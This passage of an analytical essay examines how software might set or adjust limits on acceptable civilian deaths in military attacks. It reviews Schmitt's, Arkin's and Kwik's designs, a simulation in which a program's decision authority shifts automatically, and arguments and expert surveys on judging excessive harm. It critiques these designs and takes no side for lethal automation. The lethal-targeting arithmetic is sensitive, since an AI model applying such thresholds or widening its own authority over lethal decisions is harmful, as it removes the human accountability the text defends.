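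Misidentifying an object can distort both the estimate of civilian deaths and the ceiling it is compared with. Schmitt requires an autonomous weapon to treat as civilian any person or object that it cannot satisfactorily identify as a lawful target, and to count the expected harm to them. Suppose a tractor stands beside a lone, stationary tank, and the estimate of 2.5 deaths includes the tractor's driver, whom the attack would certainly kill. The ceiling is two, so the weapon should not attack. If it mistakes the tractor for a second tank, it leaves the driver out of the estimate, which falls to 1.5, and the apparent concentration of tanks raises the ceiling to three, so it attacks. How often this happens depends on another adjustable number, the amount of doubt about a target's identity that operators allow. Schmitt would accept more doubt on an active battlefield than in a quiet area.

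All of this was a proposal, and Schmitt wrote that no fully autonomous weapon had yet gone beyond the design stage. He called his examples "highly simplistic" and expected that real algorithms would have to be far more sophisticated. He also thought that an algorithm need not foresee everything, since people are also surprised in combat and the law requires only reasonableness. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, add that people would still be involved with any such weapon, because a designer or operator has to set its parameters and an operator has to decide to use it in a particular place. This is true of the starting values, but it is less reassuring about a ceiling that the weapon computes an hour later from what its sensors detect.

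### What an average leaves out

The estimate of 2.5 deaths is an average, and very different attacks can have the same average. One attack might be equally likely to kill two people or three. Another might have a 90 per cent chance of killing one person, a night watchman in a warehouse, and a 10 per cent chance of killing sixteen, because families sometimes shelter in the cellar:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.5

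A ceiling of three allows both attacks, although the second could kill more than five times that many people. In twenty independent attacks of the second kind, the chance that at least one kills sixteen people is about 88 per cent. A commander who saw only the figure of 2.5 would not know about this risk.

The *Tallinn Manual*'s experts would disagree about how to count the families in the cellar. If the 10 per cent chance is too speculative to count, the estimate is one death, and the attack passes in all six cases in the table, even when the target is a lone tank driving away. If the sixteen deaths count in full, it fails in all six. Programmers could add a second limit, such as refusing any attack with more than a 5 per cent chance of killing ten or more people, but somebody would have to choose those numbers too.

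### Looking up the permitted harm

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had simulated a weapon like Schmitt's several years earlier. With money from the US Army Research Office, he and two colleagues wrote a program they called an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between an armed drone's control software and its weapons. Whenever the control software generates a command to use lethal force, the governor checks the command and can block it.

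The check has four steps. The governor first checks whether the drone has identified the target with the level of certainty that people set before the mission. It then looks for any prohibition that the attack would break, such as the ban on attacking hospitals. Next it looks for a rule of engagement that requires the attack, since it does not allow lethal force merely because nothing forbids it. It assesses proportionality only after these three steps.

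For that last step, the target has a "military necessity" level from one to five, and a table matches each level to a permitted amount of collateral damage. The governor permits none at level one, low damage at level two, medium damage at levels three and four, and high damage at level five. Arkin's group called these values purely hypothetical. Of the five functions, this is selection, because people fix the permitted harm for each level and the program looks it up. In the published tests, the level was part of the mission's set-up, so the governor did not work out the target's importance. Level five has in effect no ceiling, because the table has no category for harm that is too great for any target.

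The governor also searches for a less harmful way to attack. It starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target. For each point that breaks no prohibition, it calculates what the designers call "carnage" and selects the point with the least. If that is still more than the target's level allows, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and there is no attack if no weapon passes.

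This search combines two separate legal duties, precaution and proportionality, and does not quite fulfil either. It stops at the first weapon with acceptable harm. Suppose a bomb has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the target and would kill one civilian, while a missile has an 88 per cent chance and would kill none. If the table permits one death, the published procedure selects the bomb without trying the missile, unless the initial ranking of weapons already accounts for the difference. The duty to take precautions would normally require the missile. The carnage estimate also includes casualties among enemy fighters and friendly troops, which the proportionality rule does not count.

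Arkin's group demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone armed with guns, missiles and 500-pound bombs. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a bomb that spared both buildings, though it might have killed the people in the taxi. If no such point had existed, the governor would have blocked the attack, because the convoy's level allowed only limited harm. At level five, the table would have let it damage the apartment building but not the hospital.

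These tests show that the program follows its rules when the simulator gives it correct information, but not that a drone could tell a taxi from a military car. The designers assumed that engineers would eventually solve that problem. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin calls the work "very preliminary and subject to major revision". His list of unsolved problems includes better recognition of civilians and techniques for adapting the program's ethical constraints if it violates its norms. The second would be a further kind of automated adjustment, since the program would change its own limits in response to its violations.

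Arkin's case for continuing rests mainly on how badly people behave. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and he argues that a machine need not feel anger or protect itself. This evidence is relevant to a frightened patrol at a checkpoint, but much less so to thresholds, because an officer who accepts too many deaths in an air strike may be calm and following orders.

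His group did prototype a companion program, an adviser that deals with responsibility before the mission begins, described in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009). A later project, funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, turns to testing. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, reuses the convoy, hospital, apartment building and taxi, and proposes simulating many variants of the scene to give each weapon a score. Zero would mean that the proposed use is illegal, one would mean that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers would mean that it exceeds that minimum. Parts of the method are still under development.

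Such a score would be useful only if the designers had the law right, but the paper defines proportionality as using no more force than the military objective requires. Under that definition, an attack with the smallest bomb that could destroy one truck would count as proportionate even if it killed fifty civilians.

### Dividing harm by advantage

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, a 2022 paper by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, sets out a more ambitious design for a system that would run every legal test in the targeting cycle, from choosing targets to minimising harm. The system would first list the possible attacks, each with its own target, weapon and method. For each attack, it would predict the possible results and their probabilities, then score every result for military advantage and for incidental harm. The scores would come from a machine-learning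 model trained on sample results that people had scored.

The system would then average the scores, weighting each by its probability, and apply a short test. An attack is legal if

incidental harm ÷ military advantage ≤ p

where p is the highest acceptable ratio. Suppose that people score both quantities from 0 to 10 and set p at 0.4. An attack on a command post with an advantage of 8 passes if the harm is no more than 3.2. An attack on a supply truck with an advantage of 2 passes only if the harm is no more than 0.8. Nobody has changed p, but the command post has four times the truck's allowance. The harm ceiling therefore moves with every target, as it does in Schmitt's proposal, but here the program also works out how much the target is worth.

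The ceiling therefore depends heavily on the model that produces the scores. If retraining raises the model's score for command posts from 8 to 10, the permitted harm rises from 3.2 to 4. Even if an army prohibited any change to p, its limits would still change whenever retraining changed the scores.

Kwik and colleagues see it as a strength that their design separates the part that predicts and scores from the part that applies the legal tests. Neural networks, which are hard to inspect, could do the predicting and scoring, while explicit rules would do the testing. They argue that this is legally acceptable because the law has never prescribed how a commander should arrive at a value for harm or advantage. But the rules, which anyone can inspect, do little more than divide one number by another. An investigator could confirm that 0.38 is below 0.4 without learning why the model gave the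 target an advantage of 8, which a court would want to know. A commander's reasons may also be obscure, but an investigator can at least question the commander.

The architecture uses the same ratio for the duty to minimise harm, choosing the attack with the least harm relative to advantage. In a hypothetical case, one attack has a harm of 3 and an advantage of 10, a ratio of 0.30, and another has a harm of 2 and an advantage of 6, a ratio of 0.33. The system would choose the first attack, although it is more harmful. That may sometimes be right, since the law requires only feasible precautions and, as Kwik and colleagues point out, lets a commander reject a precaution that sacrifices too much advantage. A fixed ratio sets that limit in advance for every attack. Because both scores are averages, the ratio also fails to show that the cellar holds sixteen people one night in ten.

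Kwik and colleagues wrote a position paper to show that programmers could in principle express the legal tests. They did not build the system, and they took no position on whether anyone could build its individual parts. They suggest that a real device might use only some of those parts. For example, a decision aid might sort targets and estimate harm, and a smart missile might run only the proportionality test. They give no value for p, and whether one could exist is part of a larger dispute about whether excessiveness can be computed at all.

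### Learning from past approvals

The model in that architecture would learn from scores that people assign to train it. A program could instead learn a threshold from commanders' past decisions. None of these designs does this, but such a program would be simple to build because armed forces already keep records of estimates and approvals.

Peter Gersten recalls that none of his requests for a higher NCV were refused. If he is right, the records of those requests would mislead a program trained on them, because they would contain no refusals. Nothing in the data would stop the program from raising the threshold to the highest number he ever requested.

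The error would also be hard to correct. Once the program had raised the threshold, strikes below the new number would no longer go to the senior commander, who therefore could not refuse them, and the record would never show that any of them should have been refused. Training on decisions from an emergency would cause a similar problem. A model trained on approvals in Gaza in October 2023 would treat limits that Israel's commanders introduced on the day of an attack as ordinary practice.

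### When the program's own authority changes

In the designs so far, the software applies a limit by itself. Maathuis and Cools simulated a person and a program assessing proportionality together in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025). Their hypothetical operation uses a cyberattack to shut down a coastal city's air defences for an hour so that piloted aircraft can enter. Damage to shared networks could endanger civilians by cutting hospital data links and disrupting the control of shipping.

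The simulation, which they wrote in Python, follows six quantities: the person's expertise, the program's competence, their shared understanding of the situation, the person's trust in the program, the person's mental workload, and the authority that the program has to act. What moves automatically here is therefore the program's share of the decision, and not the number of acceptable deaths. An approval threshold does a similar job among officers. The authority follows a formula:

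rate of change of authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared understanding − 0.25 × uncertainty

At the start, trust is 0.40, shared understanding is 0.25 and uncertainty about the environment is 0.35. The formula gives 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, so the program's authority begins to rise.

For about the first half-hour, the person and the program work well together and learn from each other. The proportionality score, which balances military advantage against civilian harm, stays slightly above zero. Then trust collapses and the program loses its authority. Military advantage falls below zero while expected civilian harm remains high. The score is positive for only 44 per cent of the hour, and Maathuis and Cools conclude that the team must delay, abandon or replan the attack.

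Several of these outputs are odd. The military advantage falls because the model makes it depend partly on the program's authority. The value of shutting down an air-defence network actually depends on the aircraft that need to get past it, not on whether an officer trusts the software. The link also creates a bad incentive, because the same attack looks more proportionate the more authority the commander delegates to the program.

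A negative advantage would mean that the attack helps the enemy. If a programmer entered such a value into the ratio test from 2022, dividing a positive harm by it would give a negative number. Any negative number is below p, so the test would label the attack legal. The 2022 architecture separately checks that the attack achieves the commander's goals, which should catch this case, but a device that ran only the proportionality test would need its own safeguard.

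The 44 per cent figure has no clear legal meaning either, because the proportionality rule does not require the score to be favourable for any minimum share of an hour.

Some of the printed equations also contradict their descriptions. In the equation for trust, the quality of the program's explanations has a minus sign, so better explanations reduce trust, although the text describes the term as protection against opaque recommendations. If the code has the same sign, good explanations may have contributed to the collapse that Maathuis and Cools attribute to a volatile environment. The paper prints no equation for military advantage, civilian harm or the proportionality score, so readers cannot check how the model weighs advantage against harm.

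Maathuis and Cools consider the model useful because it reproduces behaviour expected from military doctrine, such as a program losing autonomy when uncertainty is high. But they wrote that behaviour into the formula for authority, so its appearance in the output is weak evidence of how real teams would behave. No officers took part, and the operation was imaginary. For future versions, they propose connecting the uncertainty figure to live data on risk and adding a harm estimator that allows for chance. Such an estimator could report the one-in-ten risk of sixteen deaths separately from the average of 2.5.

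## The argument that excessiveness must be judged by a person

Many lawyers and philosophers hold that only a person can judge whether civilian harm is excessive, even though a program can divide a harm score by an advantage score and report whether an attack passes. They give three reasons. Machines may be unable to assess military advantage in context. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so there may be nothing for a machine to compute. And even if a machine judged as well as a person, a person may still have to understand the deaths and answer for them. Writers often fail to separate these reasons, although better software could help a machine assess context without making it answerable for the deaths.

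Most of this debate concerns autonomous weapons. Thresholds raise a further difficulty, because some objections to software that shifts a threshold also apply to fixed thresholds. A general who set a number last month could not have considered today's circumstances either.

### Military advantage in context

The argument from context has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether civilian harm is excessive depends on the military advantage of the particular attack.
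2. That advantage depends on the attacker's plans and on circumstances that keep changing.
3. Software cannot assess those plans and circumstances well enough.
4. Software therefore cannot judge whether the harm is excessive.

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) quotes two critics who make versions of this argument. Jarna Petman, an international lawyer, argues that people can weigh military advantage against the protection of civilians only case by case. The philosopher Peter Asaro adds that the judgement itself partly sets the values on each side, so they are not fixed beforehand.

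Premise 1 restates the treaty. Premise 2 is true of many targets. Zając gives the example of a tank blocking a road. Destroying it is worth little unless a commander plans an offensive along that road.

Premise 3 is a claim about technology, so it can go out of date. Heller, who defends autonomous weapons, accepts it for some environments, partly because of doubts Schmitt raised in 2013.

Schmitt replies to the critics that the law requires reasonableness, not perfection. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which is critical of autonomous weapons, also grants that people cannot perfectly tell soldiers from civilians, so nobody can reasonably demand that machines do. "Well enough" in premise 3 should therefore mean about as well as a reasonable commander, and examples of programs making mistakes do not establish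 the premise by themselves.

This reply lowers the standard without showing that any program meets it. Suppose a program rates a bridge as a valuable target because enemy lorries cross it every night. The commander plans to send her own tanks over it tomorrow, so destroying it would hurt her own side. If nobody has told the program about the plan, its rating leaves out the fact that matters most, which is a kind of mistake a reasonable commander would not make.

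A human pilot might not know about the plan either. Maziar Homayounnejad, whom Zając quotes, observes that junior commanders often do not know what a target is worth in the wider plan, and should call off an attack on their own initiative only if the civilian harm would be extreme. In Zając's account, a tank crew usually has much simpler reasons for attacking an enemy tank: it might have killed them, or destroying more tanks than they lose will eventually win the war. According to a post on the Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, the commander who authorises the attack is responsible for the legal analysis, not the soldier who carries it out. The argument from context is therefore a reason to give the judgement to whoever knows the plan, which excludes many people as well as many programs.

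Taken strictly, the argument also rules out thresholds that people fix in advance, at least when they replace a commander's judgement. Markus Wagner, a critic of autonomous weapons, wrote that nobody can determine beforehand the value of destroying a radar installation at a particular moment. Zając replies that artillery shells and torpedoes also reach their targets some time after the decision to fire. If no judgement stayed valid even briefly, nobody could lawfully use those weapons near civilians.

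Zając proposes that commanders attach a "price tag" to each class of target. Every few days they would decide how many civilian deaths they could accept for destroying, say, an ordinary tank in a given sector. This limit would reflect only the minimum advantage of depriving the enemy of a tank, and the weapon would treat any further tactical advantage as zero. He admits that even this minimum can be too high, since destroying an abandoned tank achieves little and destroying one whose crew is about to surrender may achieve nothing.

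With those exceptions, the argument from context has little force against a low fixed threshold, because such a threshold errs towards restraint. If commanders set it at one civilian death, the weapon will pass up some attacks that they would have approved. But if a program raises the threshold to four because it infers that the tank is about to break through the line, the three extra deaths it allows depend entirely on that inference, which is the kind of assessment that premise 3 calls into question. Homayounnejad suggests programming simpler adjustments, based on facts such as how many other targets the attackers have already destroyed. A machine can establish that more easily than an enemy crew's intentions, though somebody must still decide how much each fact should change the threshold.

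### No common unit

Another argument would apply even if the program knew everything about the battle:

1. To calculate whether one thing outweighs another, one must express both in the same unit.
2. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit.
3. Nobody can therefore calculate whether the harm outweighs the advantage.
4. Software can only calculate.
5. Software therefore cannot judge whether the harm is excessive, so a person must.

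Premise 2 is hard to deny. Zając calls the problem arguably intractable and says it arises even between different kinds of civilian harm. He thinks that anyone who would make seven families homeless to save one life, but never eight, would seem insane.

The problem is in the argument's final step. If the lack of a common unit for civilian harm and military advantage made comparison impossible, a person could not compare them either, and the proportionality rule would forbid nothing. The argument works only if people can compare the two without a common unit.

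Civilian harm and military advantage can be compared, at least in extreme cases. *Collateral kids*, by Provost and Wijenayake, distinguishes incommensurable values, which share no unit, from incomparable ones. Louise Doswald-Beck, an expert on the law of war, has said that nobody can state that a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając agrees if she means an exact number, such as 241. But he believes reasonable people would nearly always agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy one tank is excessive, and that killing one civilian usually is not. Anyone who denied this would have to explain what commanders and judges are doing when they apply the rule against excessive civilian harm.

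If people can make such comparisons, software might learn to reproduce them from examples without a common unit. Zając objects that a program trained this way would imitate moral reasoning without engaging in it, and that it would need a large collection of correctly decided cases, which lawyers and ethicists may be unable to supply. These objections are serious, but neither follows from the lack of a common unit. The first concerns who is entitled to judge, and the second concerns the quality of the training data.

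Broader categories do not remove the need for human choices either. J. D. Wright proposed classifying both the harm and the advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. Marginal harm would be acceptable for a substantial advantage, and substantial harm would be excessive for a marginal one. If both were moderate, the attack would be proportionate, though Wright advised against it in a campaign against insurgents. A program could apply this grid instantly, but as Zając notes, people would have to argue about what "moderate" means.

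### The captain and his two wounded men

Harm and advantage do seem to share a unit when the advantage of an attack is that it saves soldiers' lives. The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that a state may value its own civilians above enemy civilians, but must give roughly equal weight to the lives of its soldiers and those of enemy civilians. In his view, an attack that saves 100 soldiers and kills 101 enemy civilians is not necessarily disproportionate, but one that kills significantly more enemy civilians than it saves soldiers is wrong.

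Zając applies this ratio to a case from Gary Solis, a scholar of the law of war. An American captain with two wounded men was under fire from a building that he knew contained a mother and her child. He tried other ways to drive the occupants out, then fired missiles at the building, killing the mother and child and probably some Taliban fighters.

If the two men would have died without evacuation, the captain exchanged two civilian lives for two soldiers' lives, which Hurka's ratio allows. If he had seen two mothers with two children each, the ratio would have been six civilians to two soldiers. In Zając's view, the captain would then have had to let his men die or attempt a more dangerous rescue.

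The calculation depends heavily on the medical estimate. Suppose each of the two soldiers had a 50 per cent chance of surviving where he lay and a 90 per cent chance if the patrol could evacuate him. The missiles would then save 0.8 soldiers on average (2 × 0.4) and kill two civilians, or two and a half civilians for every soldier saved. A captain under fire cannot work this out, but a program with good medical data perhaps could. This example is about as favourable to automated adjustment as any, because both sides of the comparison are lives and the arithmetic is easy.

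But the one-to-one ratio is a moral choice that not everyone accepts. Lawyers disagree about whether the safety of the attacker's troops counts as military advantage. Provost and Wijenayake report that Australia and New Zealand declared that it does when they ratified the 1977 Protocol, but many practitioners resist the idea because it would weaken the protection of civilians. On the narrowest view, the captain could count only the defeat of the fighters in the building as military advantage. A program would need one of these positions built in before it could begin the calculation.

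The ratio is also of little use outside rescues. Zając notes that commanders can seldom estimate how many lives an attack will save, and the value of a captured hill or a destroyed radar is hard to convert into lives. Even in a rescue, a program that set the harm ceiling equal to the number of soldiers it expected to save would allow twenty civilian deaths to save twenty trapped soldiers. Hurka might accept that result, but an officer who agreed to the rule with two wounded soldiers in mind might not.

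### Whether a child should count for more

The calculation changes again if the child in the building counts for more than an adult. Provost and Wijenayake argue that the law of war, read as a whole, already requires giving children this greater weight. They describe a drone crew watching an isolated house with eight people inside, one of whom leads an armed group. The crew then learns that six of the others are children under ten at a birthday party. Provost and Wijenayake believe this discovery should affect the proportionality judgement, even though the number of people in the house is the same.

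Their reasons are both moral and legal. Children are more vulnerable than adults and do less to bring danger on themselves, and the Geneva Conventions give them special protection in several other settings. The law also gives some objects more weight than others. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered the "great symbolic value" of the Old Bridge of Mostar when it assessed the proportionality of an attack. Provost and Wijenayake see no reason in principle why a child cannot weigh more than an adult if a historic bridge can weigh more than an ordinary one.

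They also interviewed ten current or former members of the Canadian, Indian, Israeli, Dutch and Sri Lankan armed forces. A retired Israeli military lawyer told them that targeted killings had followed a "basic rule that you cannot kill children". They note, however, that the war that began in October 2023 changed how Israel assessed such harm. Interviews with ten volunteers cannot establish what armies generally do, but they suggest that some officers already treat children differently, although the treaty does not address the point.

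No treaty gives a ratio. Daniel Reisner, a former head of international law in the Israeli military, asked whether a dead child equals one dead adult or five. In the birthday case, the crew must count the eighth person as a civilian unless evidence shows otherwise, bringing the civilian count to seven. The table applies three possible weights and an invented harm ceiling of fifteen.

| Weight of each child | Weighted harm | Attack under a ceiling of 15 |
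|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Allowed |
| 2 | 13 | Allowed |
| 5 | 31 | Refused |

The weight given to each civilian determines whether the attack is excessive, and no fact about the house can show which weight is right. Software that only counts civilians still makes this choice, because giving them all the same weight is also a position in the dispute.

Most lawyers take this position. Some fear that giving extra weight to some civilians will lead to giving less to others, such as prisoners. Others object that giving children extra weight discriminates against adults, especially men. Provost and Wijenayake reply that extra weight for children takes nothing away from anyone else and only means that commanders must reconsider more attacks. That is right if the only question is whether to attack, but not always if a commander is choosing between two ways of attacking. Suppose one would kill two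 children and the other three adults. If each child counts double, the weighted harm is four for the first and three for the second, so the commander would choose the attack that kills more people.

Zając rejects any ranking of civilian lives because he thinks it is more likely to make some groups seem like legitimate targets than to make attackers careful. An attack that Provost and Wijenayake themselves describe gives this fear some support. In February 2010 an American drone crew was following three pickup trucks in the Afghan province of Uruzgan when analysts reported one or two children near the vehicles. The crew objected, and the analysts changed the description to "adolescents". One analyst took this to mean ages nine to fourteen, while another took it to mean seven to thirteen and added that in war such people are considered dangerous. The attack order that reached the helicopter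 crews did not mention children. The attack killed between 16 and 23 people and injured twelve others, including children aged five, twelve and fourteen. Investigators concluded that everyone in the trucks was a civilian.

A rule that gave children extra weight might have made the crew more careful, or given them another reason to dispute the label "child". In a program, that label would come from an age classifier, and an update that classified more twelve-year-olds as adults would allow more attacks.

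People who set a ceiling by hand must also decide how to weigh lives, so the lack of a common unit is not an objection to fixed thresholds as such. Reisner wanted a number so that he could instruct soldiers, and he thought almost any number could serve as a benchmark. His view is easier to accept if the number only prompts a closer look at an attack than if it determines whether the attack goes ahead.

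The lack of a common unit is, however, a good objection to a program that revises the exchange rate from experience. A casualty model can learn from its errors because investigators can count the dead after an attack. But no observation could show that destroying a tank was worth three civilian lives instead of two. A program that moves the rate from two to three must have learned something else, such as how often commanders approved attacks. The objection does not apply to a program that keeps the rate people chose and applies it to new facts, such as the number of soldiers trapped. Provost and Wijenayake warn that software hides such value choices more effectively than older methods did, so people would need to write the rate down where others could question it.

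### Attacks that remain in doubt

Reasonable people disagree about many attacks that fall between the obvious cases. Zając imagines one that would kill three enemy soldiers and two civilians, with no other military advantage. He thinks it might be acceptable in fierce urban fighting and would be hard to defend in most other settings, but would almost certainly be lawful anywhere. On this reading, an attack is unlawful only if the harm clearly outweighs the advantage, so the attacker gets the benefit of the doubt.

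Adil Haque, a legal philosopher, would reverse this as a matter of ethics. He argues that because "harming civilians is wrong unless it is proportionate", a commander who cannot find a decisive reason to think an attack justified should refuse it. He adds that commanders tend to overestimate the advantage of moves they already favour. Haque's presumption would also make the rule's vagueness benefit civilians, whereas Judith Gardam, another scholar of the law of war, observed that it favours the military.

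Haque's presumption would also make the judgement easier to automate. Suppose commanders agree that one civilian death is acceptable for destroying a certain tank and that forty are excessive, but disagree about everything in between. A program that had to find the exact limit would be attempting something commanders cannot do. Under the presumption, people could set the ceiling at one death without resolving the disagreement. Zając thinks autonomous weapons could meet this stricter standard in the limited settings he describes.

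It is hard to say when a case is clear. A model may report 99 per cent confidence that twelve deaths are acceptable only because every commander in its training data accepted twelve. That figure measures how closely the new case matches the old ones, and the old decisions may all have been wrong. Agreement among experts is a better guide to whether a case is clear, and researchers can measure it, but experts can share a prejudice too.

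Refusing doubtful attacks can also lead to deaths. If the captain was unsure whether the missiles were justified, Haque's presumption required him to hold fire, and his two wounded men might have died. Haque can answer that soldiers accept risks that civilians do not, but he would have to give the same answer if twenty men had been wounded.

Under this presumption, a program may refuse more attacks when the case for them becomes uncertain, but it may not raise a ceiling into the disputed range merely because it has found no clear reason against doing so. The same restriction applies to people who set a ceiling in advance, so Haque's view would also have condemned a standing allowance of twenty civilians for any fighter of any rank.

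### Someone to answer for the deaths

The remaining argument does not depend on any weakness in the software:

1. Accepting civilian deaths is justified only if someone who understands what those deaths mean decides to accept them and can answer for that decision.
2. A machine can neither understand the deaths nor answer for them.
3. A machine therefore may not decide how many civilian deaths to accept, even if its decisions would be as good as a person's.

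Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, held a strict version of this argument. Heller quotes Heyns's view that a machine could not do justice to the gravity of using force, "even if it may be more accurate than humans", and that a human being must "decide afresh" each time. In another work, Heyns (2017) denied that a robot's autonomy is comparable to the human autonomy that makes people moral agents. Kahn (2022) quotes Asaro's similar view that we cannot accept an automated system that decides to take a human life.

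Heller denies that machines decide anything, and he does not claim that they understand death. An autonomous weapon follows rules that people have programmed, so when it kills, the people who chose its targets made the decision to kill. On this view, someone has met the demand in premise 1 before the weapon takes off.

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), the political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic doubt that this is enough. They question whether programming a system whose particular actions nobody can foresee is the same as deciding to kill in the moment. Heller had pointed out that soldiers sometimes fire into an area to find out whether the enemy is there, without knowing whom they may hit. Schwarz and Renic answer that those soldiers still understand what it means to kill a person.

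Their doubt is strongest when a rule produces a number nobody had considered, such as the 23 deaths that the generals' rule for rocket launchers allowed for a large group. The generals wrote the rule and should answer for it, but they did not decide to accept 23 deaths in the sense premise 1 requires.

Heller's main objection is to premise 1. Suppose that human commanders would cause 100 civilian deaths in a campaign and that a machine would achieve the same military results with 80. Anyone who insists on human judgement regardless of results must accept twenty more deaths. A writer who rejects autonomous weapons on grounds of duty raises the same difficulty in a piece for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, asking whether that position would be too demanding if the weapons reduced casualties by even 10 per cent.

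Heller adds that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who does not exist. Real soldiers are tired and frightened, and psychologists have found many biases in how people decide under pressure. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, his answer to Schwarz and Renic, he therefore argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers would. He thinks autonomous weapons may soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. He promises to join the campaign against them if they turn out to be worse than soldiers everywhere.

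Schwarz and Renic deny that they idealise soldiers. They argue that the law of war is meant for fallible human beings who can take responsibility, and that measurable results alone are not enough to assess killing. They also accuse Heller of making the mistake he finds in others, because he compares real soldiers with imagined machines. They argue that the systems armies can actually get are likely to depend on incomplete and incorrect data.

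Heller replies that if proponents of this argument are only predicting that machines will do worse than people, evidence could change their minds. If they reject the comparison altogether, they must defend the extra deaths that would follow if machines did better. He also asks why a person's understanding of death would make war less violent. Perhaps they are thinking of mercy, since only a person can choose to spare someone they could lawfully kill, but Heller believes such mercy may do more harm than good.

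His question is fair, but it partly assumes the point in dispute. Schwarz and Renic need not show that human judgement saves lives if they are claiming that people owe human judgement to those they may kill. Similarly, a defendant may have a right to hear a judge's reasons even if a secret formula would convict fewer innocent people. But Schwarz and Renic do not explain how many additional deaths such a duty could justify, and the people who would die have the strongest claim to an answer.

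Heller's comparison also works less well for excessiveness than for identifying targets. He argues that the law of war mostly has a "machine logic", because its rules depend on visible distinctions such as whether a soldier is fighting or surrendering. After an attack, investigators can establish that a supposed tank was a pickup truck, but no physical evidence shows whether six deaths were too many. Bo, another critic in the exchange, objected that nobody can compare machine errors with human errors without clear benchmarks for human decisions. Heller cites psychological experiments and statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot, but neither establishes which judgements about excessiveness are correct. A state might therefore be able to meet his burden of proof for a program that estimates civilian deaths but not for one that decides how many are acceptable.

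Premise 1 may also rule out fixed thresholds, depending on how strictly one reads it. If a person must decide afresh each time, as Heyns held, then a weapon that applies a fixed harm ceiling by itself is as unacceptable as one that adjusts the ceiling. An approval threshold, fixed or shifting, satisfies even this strict reading because an officer still decides on every attack.

On a looser reading, the requirement is met if a person who understands the stakes has set the ceiling and can answer for it. Zając defends fixed ceilings in this way, arguing that there is nothing inhuman in following an algorithm that competent people drafted beforehand. He compares it to medical triage and to the formulas that decided who received Covid vaccines first. The comparison is imperfect, since civilians near a target have no say in a formula that may lead to their deaths, but it does show that a rule can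 express human judgement even when the people who wrote it are no longer involved.

When a program adjusts the ceiling on civilian deaths, there may be no person who can justify the new number. If a general set the ceiling at five, an investigator can ask her why she accepted five deaths. If a program learned a ceiling of twelve from past approvals, she can explain why she trusted the program, but nobody can explain why twelve deaths were acceptable. A general who lets a colonel set the ceiling has not approved the number either, but the colonel can explain why he chose it. If a program only selects from a list of ceilings that the general approved, she can still justify every number on the list, though not always the program's choice among them.

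The same problem arises when a program lowers a limit. If software had cut the captain's limit to zero that morning and his two men had died while he held his fire, their families would also want to know who had decided to lower it.

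## How consistently experts and language models judge excessive harm

Heller would accept a machine that follows the law of war at least as well as soldiers do. Applying his test to excessive harm requires knowing how well people judge it. Researchers can't check these judgements against physical evidence, but they can measure whether people agree about the same attack, whether they accept more deaths for a more valuable target, and whether irrelevant details sway them. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), De Wijze, Statman and colleagues tested all three in experts. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) had already published detailed figures from the experiment in a Hebrew paper, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*.

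### A headquarters and an air base

The researchers questioned 1,483 people: 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. The officers had served for 17 years on average, and about 62 per cent had combat experience.

All participants read about the same imaginary war, in which country B has invaded country A without justification and the fighting has lasted two weeks. In the first scenario, country A can bomb the general headquarters of B's forces, which would have considerable strategic value. In the second, the target is a fairly small air base, one of three that B uses. Both targets are beside densely populated areas, and the chance to attack will probably pass by the next day. The researchers specified that no attack causing less harm would bring the same advantage, so participants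 did not have to think about precautions.

Participants who accepted the target as legitimate then said how many civilian deaths the attack could justify. They could answer none, almost any number or a maximum they filled in themselves, or say they had no reasoned answer. Most of the academics and officers who gave one of the first three answers filled in a maximum, which suggests that they understood the rule. The public split fairly evenly among those three answers.

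The maximums people filled in varied enormously. The table gives their median and the range that contains the middle half.

| Target | Group | Median maximum of civilian deaths | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 |
| Headquarters | Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 |
| Headquarters | Public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 |
| Air base | Academics | 50 | 15 to 100 |
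| Air base | Officers | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Air base | Public | 40 | 12 to 100 |

An officer at the lower end of the middle half of answers would refuse to bomb the headquarters at 31 expected deaths, while one at the upper end would accept 200. These figures cover only people who named a number (66 academics and 99 officers for the headquarters). Others, for instance, chose an extreme answer or said they had no reasoned one.

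On average, academics and officers accepted more deaths for the more valuable target, the headquarters, than for the air base, while the public showed no reliable difference. The officers' median was 50 for both targets, so the difference in their average came from answers away from the median.

Statman and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement. Lawyers and philosophers differed little, as did officers with and without combat experience. Nationality made a large difference. Americans in both expert groups tended to give higher numbers and to disagree more among themselves. The researchers connect this with people's known tendency to perceive differences less sharply as quantities grow. For example, going from 10 deaths to 60 feels like a bigger step than going from 510 to 560.

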